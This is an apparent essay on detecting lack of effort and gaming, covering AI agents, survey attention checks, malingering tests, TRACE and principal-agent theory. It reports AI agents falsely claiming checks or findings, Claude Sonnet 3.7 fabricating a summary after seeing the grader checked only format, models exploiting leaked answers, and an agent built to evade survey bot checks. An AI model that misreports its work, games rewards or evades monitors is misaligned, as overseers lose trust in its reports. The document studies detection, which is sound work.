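An agent can reach a correct result without good grounds for acting. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. If it refunded the right charge without first checking that it was a duplicate, it would still receive the full reward under a system based on results. They therefore tested whether agents gathered the necessary evidence before acting. Their evaluation program tracks what each agent has established and about which record,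 so looking up one charge does not count as checking another.

Lin and colleagues found that agents were much better at judging a proposed action than at investigating and acting themselves. Given the details of a proposed action, Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, correctly decided whether to allow, block or defer it in 97.7 percent of cases. It succeeded in 60.3 percent of tasks that required it to gather the evidence and then take one correct action. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, scored 96.5 and 52.7 percent. Agents often acted too early or stopped before they had investigated enough, but usually acted correctly once they had the evidence. The failure rates on these tasks don't measure how often agents game, because an agent can miss a check through an ordinary mistake.

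### Claims of work that did not happen

An agent can also report a check that it never ran. If its reward depends on the report, the false report is a simulated signal. A judge model that reads only the agent's final message cannot verify that the agent ran the check, and judges that accepted "Solution" as an answer may also accept "all tests passed".

In a trace from Wang and colleagues, a partly trained agent had to write a list of find-and-replace rules that turns a chess position into every position White could reach in one move. The agent began by trying to confirm an earlier finding, but its script crashed. In its next message, it still stated that the position had exactly three legal moves and that they matched the expected output. This may have been true, since the agent had already explored the task while planning, but the crashed script had not confirmed it.

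The judge rejected this stage twice and accepted it the third time, but the system overturned that last verdict because it could not find the judge's supporting quotation in the log. The judge's instructions warn that a statement that tests passed is not evidence that they ran. In this case, the instruction was not enough, and the system also had to check the judge's quotation against the log.

DeepResearcher made a similar claim when it wrote that it had found information in a tool response containing only the word "content". Neither Ma and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how often their agents make such false claims, so these examples show only that the claims occur. To avoid relying on agents' claims, Lin and colleagues score only tool calls and their effects, so their results do not measure how often an agent misreports its work.

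To measure false claims, an evaluator could compare each check that an agent reports against the log. The resulting rate depends on whether the evaluator divides by tasks or by claims. Suppose an agent completes 200 tasks, says in 100 of them that it ran the tests, and in 10 of those never ran them. It made a false claim in 5 percent of its tasks, but 10 percent of its claims were false. The second figure matters more to someone deciding whether to believe the agent, and the first would fall if the agent mentioned its tests less often. The evaluator should also count separately the cases in which the tests ran and failed but the agent reported success, because requiring the agent to run the tests would not prevent those.

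## Tests meant to tell real effort from pretence

A low examination score may mean that a student doesn't know the material or didn't try. A doctor faces the same uncertainty when someone claiming compensation for a head injury does badly on a memory test. Examiners, survey researchers, clinicians and AI researchers have all devised tests to detect a lack of effort. These tests can wrongly flag someone who tried or miss someone who didn't. Most work best when the person taking them has no reason to try to beat them.

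### Answers that arrive too fast

Schools and universities often set tests whose results matter to the institution but not to the students. They can ask students afterwards how hard they tried, but this relies on honest answers and gives a single figure for the whole test. In *Response Time Effort*, Wise and Kong (2005) instead timed each answer by computer and counted it as a rapid guess if it came before a student could have read the question. The threshold was 3 seconds for questions shorter than 200 characters, 10 seconds for those longer than 1,000, and 5 seconds for the rest.

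A student's response-time effort is the share of questions that took at least the threshold time:

$$\text{RTE} = \frac{\text{answers that were not rapid guesses}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

A student who rushes 6 of 40 questions scores 0.85. Researchers often discard results below 0.9.

The rule wrongly flags students who answer quickly because they know the answer. Researchers can estimate how common these errors are, because random guesses on questions with four options are right 25 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the rapid answers on a test are right, and students who really try are right 80 percent of the time, then about 9 percent of the rapid answers came from students who were trying. In practice, rapid answers tend to be right about as often as random guesses, which suggests that the rule wrongly flags few students.

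There is no equally simple check for the guesses that a response-time threshold misses. A student who gives up on a question and picks an option after 20 seconds has the same response time as one who spent those seconds thinking. A higher threshold would catch more of these slow guesses, but it would also catch more students who work quickly.

A student who knows the rule can get around it by waiting before each answer. On a test of 40 medium-length questions, a student who pauses for 5 seconds before each random click finishes in under four minutes with a perfect RTE of 1. While nobody acts on the measure, students have little reason to do this, since most rapid guessers presumably want to finish early. If a school made everyone below 0.9 retake the test, the pauses would be worth the time, and response times would become less trustworthy, as Campbell's census figures do when more depends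 on them.

Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, point out that the measure is meant for multiple-choice questions that students must answer before moving on. They outline a more general method for other kinds of question.

### Attention checks in online surveys

People who are paid to fill in online surveys have a reason to rush. Researchers therefore include attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them can easily answer correctly, such as one that tells respondents to select "strongly disagree". They exclude anyone who fails one check, or more than a set number.

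For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passes almost all of these tests. For each survey, the agent receives an invented identity, including an age, income, education and home state. It reads each question, answers in character and remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent. In Westwood's main tests, the agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a general prompt of about 500 words.

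Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each, with a new identity every time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, all on the same two checks. A response-time rule would probably not have caught it either, because the agent simulates a plausible reading time for someone with the education level of its assumed identity. It also moves the mouse and types one key at a time, with occasional typos.

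Some checks try to detect a machine by asking for something that few people can do. The agent declined 97.7 percent of these requests, which included writing a program in the old programming language Fortran and reciting the US Constitution. Another question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent always typed 17. The prompt had told the agent to imitate a person's limitations, which makes this behaviour less cunning than it may seem.

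In one sense the agent passed fairly, because it processed every question. Attention checks can separate careful reading from careless clicking, but survey researchers also need the answers to describe a real person.

Adding more checks could make matters worse. Suppose attentive people fail 3 percent of checks, and a researcher includes five and discards anyone who fails even one. This rule would remove about 14 percent of the attentive people but, at the average error rate Westwood measured, fewer than 1 percent of the agents.

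### How many respondents are agents

Westwood's pass rate measures what an agent can do once inside a survey, not how many agents take surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he and others conflate three things: people who use a language model to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when given the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a survey platform. They say Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey from a link. Platforms such as Prolific also check devices, track accounts over time and look for unusual patterns across many surveys, and his agent did not have to pass any of these checks.

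This seems right, and Westwood himself notes that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected for the survey. Rothschild and colleagues also object that he withheld his code, so nobody else can check the results. They declare competing interests, as one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply in May 2026, and they released it themselves.

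By then the dispute had spread to online experiments, which Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues discussed in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (2026). Westwood and Samuel Frederick answered that article with what they called evidence of real and substantial contamination. Rothschild and colleagues replied that Westwood and Frederick did not provide their questionnaire or sampling method. They added that the pair's estimate of contamination is probably too high, because the pair seem not to have applied the usual quality controls first.

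Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the most detailed count so far of AI agents answering online surveys. Researchers collected about 4,800 responses through 12 companies, and a detector flagged fewer than 1 percent as probably not written by a human. It flagged about 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth source, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific built the detector and paid for the study.

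In an earlier trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. But 124 people are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 2 percent. Every flag at the 12 companies could therefore be a mistake, which would make agents even rarer there. Missed agents are a greater worry, because the trial used five AI systems, 25 times each, and catching those is weak evidence that the detector would catch an agent designed to evade it.

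The flagged responses also showed low consistency and comprehension, whereas three chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, concludes that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. This is plausible, but a detector that caught only clumsy automation would produce the same pattern. Westwood declined to join the study and told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify its claims because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector.

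Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested its detection questions on verified humans and three AI agents, then surveyed seven platforms and found widely varying results. Researchers should therefore be wary of applying any single figure to all online surveys.

Some survey respondents who appear to be bots are people. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Leib Litman describes an international trade in survey-taking, in which people swap advice on getting into surveys and sell one another worker accounts. Some of those who look like bots speak little English. An attention check may catch them, but it would also catch honest respondents who struggle with the language.

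### Scoring worse than a coin toss

A forced-choice memory test can give clinicians much stronger evidence of pretence. The patient looks at a series of pictures, then sees each one again beside a new picture and has to say which of the two was in the series, guessing if necessary. Someone who remembers nothing should be right about half the time.

Suppose there are 20 pairs. The probability that pure guessing gives 5 or fewer correct answers is

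$$P(X \le 5) = \frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{20}{k} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021.$$

A patient with no memory of the pictures would score this badly about once in 48 attempts, but one who recognises them could do it every time by deliberately picking the wrong ones. So a score well below chance is evidence that the patient remembers the pictures, which someone feigning memory loss wants to hide.

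The probability that a particular low scorer is honest depends on how many patients pretend, as well as on the 2.1 percent. Most patients with real memory problems remember something and score above half, so an honest patient should score 5 or lower less than 2.1 percent of the time.

This rule often misses people who pretend in moderation. If a patient who knows every answer deliberately misses 80 percent of them at random, the rule catches the pretence about 80 percent of the time. If the patient misses only 60 percent, it catches about 13 percent. A patient who tosses a coin for every answer is caught no more often than someone with no memory.

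Clinicians therefore usually set the pass mark much higher. The Test of Memory Malingering uses 50 drawings, and a score below 45 on its later trials normally counts as a sign of poor effort. The test is easier than it looks, and most patients with real memory problems still pass. Someone who guesses every answer would score about 25 and fail. But the argument from chance no longer applies, because a patient can score 40 without deliberately choosing any wrong answers. People with dementia, in particular, may fail while trying their best.

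*Detection of inadequate effort on neuropsychological testing* (Sollman and Berry, 2011) combined studies of several forced-choice tests. On average, the tests correctly identified 69 percent of people who were feigning or not trying, and 90 percent of those who were trying. If 200 of 1,000 patients are feigning, a test with these rates flags 138 of them and 80 of the other 800, so more than a third of the patients it flags were trying.

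Clinicians can reduce false accusations by concluding that a patient is pretending only if the patient fails two tests. If the tests' errors are independent, the number of honest patients accused falls from 80 to 8, but the number of pretenders caught also falls, from 138 to about 95. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a patient who fails one test because of dementia will probably fail the other too.

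### What coaching changes

A patient who recognises a validity test can answer it properly and feign poor memory on the other tests. Passing therefore shows that the patient tried on that test, but it is weaker evidence of effort during the rest of the appointment. Some clinicians respond by spreading several checks through the session, or by calculating extra ones from the ordinary memory tests, so that the patient cannot tell when effort is being checked.

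To study coaching, researchers ask healthy volunteers to feign a head injury and give some of them advice. *The effects of coaching on the sensitivity and specificity of malingering measures* (Suhr and Gunstad, 2000) found coached volunteers harder to detect. *Detecting symptom- and test-coached simulators with the Test of Memory Malingering* (Powell and colleagues, 2004) compared volunteers who were advised about the symptoms of a head injury with volunteers who were advised about avoiding detection. The test still caught most people in both groups.

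Knowing the symptoms may not help much in faking a head injury, because a person who knows that such injuries harm memory must still guess how badly a real patient would do on this test. Knowing that real patients find the test easy would help more. Studies using volunteers may also understate the problem, since volunteers have much less at stake than someone with a lawsuit and don't have months to prepare.

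### Athletes who want a low score

Many sports teams test their athletes' memory and reaction time before the season. If an athlete later takes a blow to the head, a doctor compares new results with this baseline to help decide when it is safe to play. An athlete who sandbags, or deliberately does badly on the baseline test, makes a later drop harder to see and may return to play too soon.

ImPACT, a widely used computerised test, uses a few cutoffs to detect sandbagging. One flags anyone who recognises fewer than 69 percent of the words on a list. Like the pass mark of 45, these cutoffs identify scores that are implausibly low for a healthy person who is trying, but they can also flag someone who is tired, misunderstood the instructions or has a learning disability.

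Erdal (2012), in *Neuropsychological testing for sports-related concussion*, asked 75 college athletes who had taken ImPACT before to retake it and lower their scores without setting off the validity checks. Eight of them (11 percent) scored significantly worse without being detected.

This shows that sandbagging is possible but difficult, because the athlete has to score badly enough to lower the baseline but well enough to avoid every cutoff. With only 75 athletes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 20 percent. These athletes were told to cheat, so the rate doesn't show how many athletes try to. Those who do might succeed more often if a teammate told them the cutoffs.

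### Cutting a model's reasoning short

An AI model's written reasoning can look careful even when it didn't produce the model's answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for detecting this, called TRACE. It assumes that exploiting a flaw in a task usually takes less work than solving the task. A model that is cheating should therefore be able to give the rewarded answer long before its written reasoning reaches an answer.

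The researchers take a finished piece of reasoning and cut it off at several points. At each cut, they force the model to answer immediately. For mathematics, they collect five answers per cut and calculate the share that earns the reward. They then plot this share against the fraction of the reasoning that the model had available:

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \hat{R}(x)\,dx,$$

where $\hat{R}(x)$ is the average reward when the model has a fraction $x$ of its reasoning. The score is the area under the curve.

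In an invented example, the cuts come in the middle of each fifth of the reasoning. An honest model earns the reward in 0, 0, 20, 40 and 100 percent of its forced answers, which gives a score of about 0.32. A cheating model earns it in 80, 100, 100, 100 and 100 percent, for a score of 0.96.

The researchers set the threshold at the model's average score before reinforcement learning, when they assume it did not cheat. At that stage the model earns rewards mainly on the easier problems. If it later needs less of its reasoning on harder problems than it did on those easy ones, they classify the response as cheating.

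Wang and colleagues trained small models on tasks with deliberate flaws. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in front of the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the program that checked answers accepted any negative number. To find out which responses depended on a disguised answer, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

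One problem, which had the number 0 in front of it, asked how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard. The trained model reached 2 carrots, seemed to check whether that was possible, and then answered 0. With the negative-number flaw, a model reached 22 in its reasoning but answered −22. A reader could easily mistake the 0 for a correction and the minus sign for a slip.

### Comparing TRACE with monitors that read the reasoning

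The usual alternative is a monitor, a separate language model that uses the question and reasoning to classify the response as genuine or not. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using $F_1$, the combination of precision and recall that Dariani and colleagues used for tool calls. Here, precision is the share of flagged responses that cheated, and recall is the share of cheating responses that were flagged.

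On mathematics problems with disguised answers, TRACE reached an $F_1$ of nearly 1 for a model with 3 billion parameters, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. On programming tasks, where the prompt included a solution and an instruction not to use it, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The monitors were much larger than the models they judged, with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming.

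The same $F_1$ score can result from different mixes of missed cheating and false alarms. A score of 0.6 could mean that a test flags 60 percent of the cheating responses and that 60 percent of its flags are right, or that it catches every cheating response but raises four false alarms for every three correct flags. A developer who wants to punish or discard flagged responses would need to know which.

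The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because TRACE uses the actual reward, including its flaw, and can restart the model partway through its reasoning, whereas the monitor only reads what the model writes. These advantages are a good reason for developers to use TRACE, since they have the reward and can restart the model, but most outsiders can't do the same because they have neither the reward nor that level of access.

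The length of the reasoning changed in similar ways in the cheating and honest models, so long reasoning was not evidence that the model had needed to reason.

Monitors did better when a flaw took some work to exploit. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the leaked answer as a sum, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. Models took longer to learn this trick and had to write out the calculation, which left evidence for the large monitor to find. This suggests that the methods suit different kinds of cheating, with TRACE most useful when the shortcut is so easy that models can use it without writing out any steps.

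### Easy problems and late answers

TRACE cannot distinguish a shortcut from an easy question. A model that writes a paragraph before saying that 7 × 8 is 56 could have given the answer at the start, so its score is close to 1 without cheating. The same is true of multiple-choice questions that a model can guess. Wang and colleagues say the test is meant for problems where the model has to work towards the answer as it writes.

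Some models also keep writing after they have found an answer. If training encourages this habit, scores rise on honest responses too, and the test raises more false alarms. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the rise on problems known to have no flaws and then adjusting the threshold, but they have not tested this.

The threshold can also be too high. If the model already cheated before training, its initial average score was inflated, so later cheating may not stand out. Checking the starting model on a small set of clean problems would help here too.

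A model could pass TRACE by giving wrong answers whenever someone cuts its reasoning short and the leaked answer only once the reasoning is complete, just as a student can pass a response-time check by waiting. Training gives a model no incentive to do this if developers use TRACE only to investigate. Wang and colleagues expect that a model would learn to cheat with a low score if developers penalised high scores during training, though they did not run the experiment. The tests that alter a search agent's evidence have a similar weakness once they become part of the reward.

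Developers can also use TRACE to look for flaws they don't know about. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by score alone and asked another language model what distinguished them. It correctly identified the disguised answers. Using the scores this way makes individual false alarms much less harmful, because a person can check the suspected flaw before anyone changes the training.

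### More reasoning and more gaming

Even a perfect measure of effort would not show what the effort was for. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings that allowed specification gaming, which is scoring well by doing something the developer did not intend. In one setting, a model playing a salesperson could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service model could send the link for rating its work to friendly customers but not to angry ones.

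All six models tested gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. The other three models had built-in effort settings.

The effect was weak, however. For three of the models, the margins of error overlapped, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming. In the sales task, more reasoning made the Claude models game less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro game more. Gaming also did not rise steadily with reasoning, since the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

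Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues thought more reasoning might reduce gaming if it is a kind of reflex, by giving a model time to think better of it, or increase gaming if it takes planning, by helping the model plan. The mixed results suggest that both happen, depending on the model and the task.

This need not conflict with TRACE, which treats low effort as a sign of cheating, because finding a flaw and using it are different tasks. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments had met the same flaw repeatedly in training, so using it had become easy. A model facing an unfamiliar task may need to investigate before it finds anything to exploit, and a larger reasoning budget gives it more chance to do so.

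In one task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles and found that one of the files was empty. It opened the program that would grade its work and saw that the program checked only the format. It then invented a summary of an article that did not exist, although telling the user that the file was empty would have taken less work.

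## Formal conditions under which a proxy reward fails or holds

Economists and computer scientists have proved conditions under which rewarding only part of a job, such as the format of a summary, can still get the whole job done. These results apply to any real workplace or training run that meets their assumptions, but it is usually an open question whether one does.

### When the best bonus is small or zero

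Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with an American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents, who preferred a fixed wage, expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In the model, a teacher receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for each point on a measure of basic skills, which contains some random error. The employer cannot measure higher-order thinking at all, but teachers teach some of it without a bonus. The best bonus rate is then

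$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}.$$

Here $B_1$ is what a little more effort on basic skills is worth to the employer, and $B_2$ is the same for thinking skills. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and $C_{12}$ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The teacher's risk aversion is $r$, and the variance of the measurement error is $\sigma^2$.

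The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10, an extra hour on thinking skills is worth 12, and each hour added to basic skills takes half an hour from thinking skills. The employer gains 10 and loses 6, so with no measurement error the best bonus is 4. It would be 10 if the tasks did not compete. If $C_{11}$, $C_{22}$ and $r\sigma^2$ are all 1, measurement error reduces the best bonus from 4 to about 2.3.

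If each extra hour displaced 50 minutes instead, the gain and the loss would cancel and the best bonus would be zero. If it displaced more, the employer would ideally charge teachers for high scores, but a teacher could avoid the charge by letting scores drop. So the best bonus can be zero even when the task is valuable and the employer measures it perfectly.

The formula also covers tasks where effort on one makes the other easier. $C_{12}$ is then negative, and the employer should pay more for the measured task than it is worth by itself. A similar effect may explain why paying for attendance in Udaipur did not draw effort away from teaching.

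Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns home remodelling. A builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the homeowner cannot. The builder willingly works up to some limit, say eight hours a day, and does not mind how those hours are divided. The job is worthless if the builder takes no care. Under these assumptions, any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to spend all eight hours on speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. This is true even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

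That conclusion depends on the builder having no preference between the two kinds of work. A builder who takes pride in careful work would give up only some of it for a small bonus, and the bonus might then be worth paying. The conclusion also depends on the builder doing a decent amount of work for a fixed price, which is plausible for some jobs but not others.

Besides cutting the bonus, employers can monitor quality as well as output, as factories that pay by the piece often do, or restrict the activities that compete for an employee's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with a strong incentive, and the other those that are hardest to measure.

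They find some support for the theory in fast food. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit reward for sales or profit, while franchisees, who run similar restaurants, pay the company at most 10 percent of sales. Franchisees bear the loss if they neglect the restaurant's long-term value, so strong incentives to sell are less dangerous there. However, people who buy a franchise may differ from people who take a manager's job.

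The formula applies to pay that rises in proportion to the measure. In an earlier paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that such pay is best when an employee keeps adjusting their effort while watching results accumulate. They consider their model most suitable for piece rates and commissions over a month or a year. The formula does not describe a threshold reward, where the employee receives nothing until they reach the target and the full amount once they do. To use the formula, the employer also needs to know how the tasks compete for the employee's effort, which is hard to learn about a task that nobody can measure.

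### A measure that also pays for waste

A bonus can fail even if nobody neglects useful work, because it may also pay for useless work. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), by the economist George Baker, describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. A measure is distorted if it rewards activities out of proportion to their value to the employer.

A small model lets us calculate the loss from distortion exactly. An employee chooses an amount $a_1$ of useful work and an amount $a_2$ of padding, at a personal cost of $\tfrac12(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$. The vector $f$ lists the value to the employer of one unit of each activity, and $g$ lists how much one unit of each adds to the measure. The total value is therefore $f\cdot a = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$, and the reading on the measure is $g\cdot a = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$. If the employer pays $b$ per unit on the measure,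 the employee does more of each activity until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so $a = bg$.

The employer has to pay enough to make up for all this effort, including the padding. What remains after the cost of effort is the surplus:

$$S(b) = b\,(f\cdot g) - \tfrac12 b^2|g|^2,$$

where $|g|^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries in $g$. An employer who is indifferent to risk maximises it by setting

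$$b^* = \frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2}.$$

An employer who could see and reward each activity directly would get a surplus of $\tfrac12|f|^2$. The best bonus on the measure achieves the fraction

$$\frac{(f\cdot g)^2}{|f|^2|g|^2} = \cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$ if we draw them as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, the employer loses nothing. If they are at right angles, the measure is useless and the best bonus is zero.

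Suppose only useful work has value, so $f = (1, 0)$, but padding raises the measure twice as fast as useful work does, so $g = (1, 2)$. Then $f\cdot g$ is 1 and $|g|^2$ is 5, so the best bonus is 0.2, which achieves 20 percent of the possible surplus.

| Bonus | Useful work | Padding | Share of best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0% |
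| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −300% |

Useful work increases with the bonus and reaches the ideal level at a bonus of 1. But by then the losses from padding far exceed the value of the work. An employer who looked only at useful output would think the largest bonus was best.

Risk can lower the best bonus as much as distortion does. If the employee has risk aversion $r$ and the measure has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best bonus is $f\cdot g/(|g|^2 + r\sigma^2)$. When $r\sigma^2$ is 4, even a measure that registers only useful work leads to a bonus of 0.2 and 20 percent of the possible surplus, the same as the distorted measure. Averaging four independent readings raises the noisy measure's share to 50 percent, but the distorted measure's share stays at 20 percent however many readings are averaged.

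Correcting the distortion requires a different measure. If the employer could also count padding separately, it could pay for the original reading minus twice that count, which would reward exactly the useful work. Wang and colleagues penalised their programming agents for repeated commands, which works in roughly the same way. Such penalties help only as long as the padding shows up in the second count.

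Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar result from earlier work by Baker. If an accounting system wrongly weights different contributions to profit, the employer does best to weaken the incentive.

The exact fraction depends on the model's assumptions about effort. In this model, each extra unit of padding is harder than the last, which limits how much anyone does. That might be true of writing unnecessary reports, but not of holding down a key with a weight.

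### When a rule can induce the real activity

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out whether any way of combining the measures would make real work the better choice when faking takes so little effort. In its model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among activities, each of which may raise several measures. The evaluator sees only the measures and combines them into a score that never falls when a measure rises.

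Let $\alpha_{ki}$ be how much a unit of effort on activity $k$ contributes to measure $i$. To test whether the evaluator can induce activity $j$, find the least total effort that matches one unit of it on every measure:

$$\kappa_j = \min_{y \ge 0} \sum_k y_k \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki}\,y_k \ge \alpha_{ji}\ \text{for every measure } i.$$

Doing the activity itself always takes one unit of effort, so $\kappa_j$ is never above 1. If $\kappa_j$ is below 1, some mix of other activities gives readings at least as good with less effort. The person can use the remaining effort to score higher, so no rule of this kind will induce the activity. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove the converse, that if $\kappa_j$ equals 1, some weighted sum of the measures makes it optimal to put all one's effort into activity $j$.

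Suppose a unit of effort adds 1 to recorded hours if someone works and 10 if they fake. A tenth of a unit of faking records as many hours as a whole unit of work, so $\kappa$ for work is 0.1, and any reward based on hours alone induces faking. If completed cases are also counted, and a unit of work adds 1 to that count while faking adds nothing, no amount of faking matches work on both measures, so $\kappa$ rises to 1.

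The employer still has to choose suitable weights. If hours have weight $\beta_1$ and completed cases have weight $\beta_2$, a unit of work adds $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ to the score and a unit of faking adds $10\beta_1$. Work scores higher only when $\beta_2$ is more than nine times $\beta_1$. If both weights are 1, faking adds 10 and work adds 2, so faking still scores higher even though completed cases are a good measure.

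If people learn to fake completed cases as well, the new measure may stop helping. Suppose one unit of effort can fake $s$ cases. Faking the results of one unit of work then takes 0.1 units of effort for the hours and $1/s$ units for the cases, so working can be the better choice only if $0.1 + 1/s \geq 1$. This requires $s$ to be at most about 1.1, which means that a case must be almost as hard to fake as to complete. If every measure were as easy to fake as hours, and each had to be faked separately, the employer would need at least ten measures.

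Kleinberg and Raghavan's example shows that several imperfect measures can sometimes be enough to make studying a student's best choice. An hour of studying adds 2 points each to a test and a homework score. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework. Each shortcut raises one score faster than studying does, but matching both gains from an hour of study takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. If points accumulate at constant rates, the student does best to study as long as the teacher gives each score between a third and two thirds of the weight. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, matching an hour of study would take only 48 minutes in total, and no choice of weights would make studying the best option.

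Some reward rules can induce either of two activities even when no single rule can induce both. Suppose an employer wants staff to answer letters and telephone calls. An hour of answering letters adds 1 to a count of letters, an hour of answering calls adds 1 to a count of calls, and an hour spent on a trick adds 0.7 to both counts. Rewarding letters alone gets letters answered, and rewarding calls alone gets calls answered. But an hour divided equally between them adds only 0.5 to each count, less than the trick adds, so no rule of this kind gets the same person to do both.

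The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows every activity that affects the measures and how strongly each one does so. A new gadget can therefore turn a sound rule into one that rewards faking. The model also omits audits, although an employer could count the expected penalty as part of the effort of faking. Since higher readings never lower the score, the rule cannot deduct points for padding, unlike the corrected bonus in the previous example.

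The theorem doesn't cover pass marks either, because Kleinberg and Raghavan require that, whatever the current readings, some higher reading earns more. In the hours example, suppose the bonus requires both 6 recorded hours and 6 completed cases. Six units of work satisfy both requirements, so faking hours saves no effort. The employer can set these thresholds without knowing that the critical ratio is nine, but the bonus gives nobody a reason to complete a seventh case.

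*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this approach to pass-or-fail decisions, where people put in enough effort to have a reasonably high chance of passing. It also allows a wider range of assumptions about how burdensome effort is, and includes people who do not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the measures. That seems closer to most real evaluations. People who have not discovered a shortcut cannot take it, but they also may not know which honest effort would help.

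Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that an evaluator can rely on people not knowing its rule. They argue that people can often infer a secret rule from the resulting decisions, and that secrecy gives insiders an advantage.

### Hackable and unhackable rewards

In machine learning, the choice is between policies, which determine the action a system takes in each situation. A stochastic policy may choose among several actions at random, with set probabilities. A policy's expected return is the total reward it collects on average.

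*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Let $J$ be the true return and $\tilde J$ the return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

The paper proves that if the set contains every stochastic policy, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or if both rank all policies identically, as a reward and its double do. In every other case, the proxy is hackable.

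A proxy can rank individual answers correctly and still give a higher average score to worse behaviour when an agent mixes its answers. Suppose an agent can give an empty, adequate or excellent answer, with true values of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2. An agent that gives an excellent answer 40 percent of the time and an empty one otherwise averages 0.8 on the proxy and 4 in true value. Switching to adequate answers every time raises the average proxy score to 1 but lowers the average true value to 1.

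This proxy is hackable, but optimising it fully would do a developer no harm, because the excellent answer still scores highest. Under the definition, a proxy is hackable if any loss is possible along the way, even one that training would never cause or would later undo. The theorem therefore cannot show how likely a training run is to end badly, because that depends on the policies that training reaches.

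The result also depends on the set of policies. For deterministic policies, which never choose at random, and for any finite set of stochastic policies, some non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. In the example, the proxy is unhackable if the agent must give the same kind of answer every time. But a developer's particular reward may not belong to such a pair, so someone choosing among ten finished models would still have to compare their true performance.

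The negative result is more relevant to language models, because a model normally produces text by choosing each token at random according to a set of probabilities, and training changes those probabilities gradually. The paper also finds that a developer usually can't make a proxy unhackable just by leaving some considerations out of the reward or ignoring small differences between outcomes.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

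A definition that almost every proxy fails is not much help in choosing between them. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer one that depends on where the system starts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it and describes it as less strict. It applies only to a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, such as a system's behaviour before further training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy:

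$$J(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

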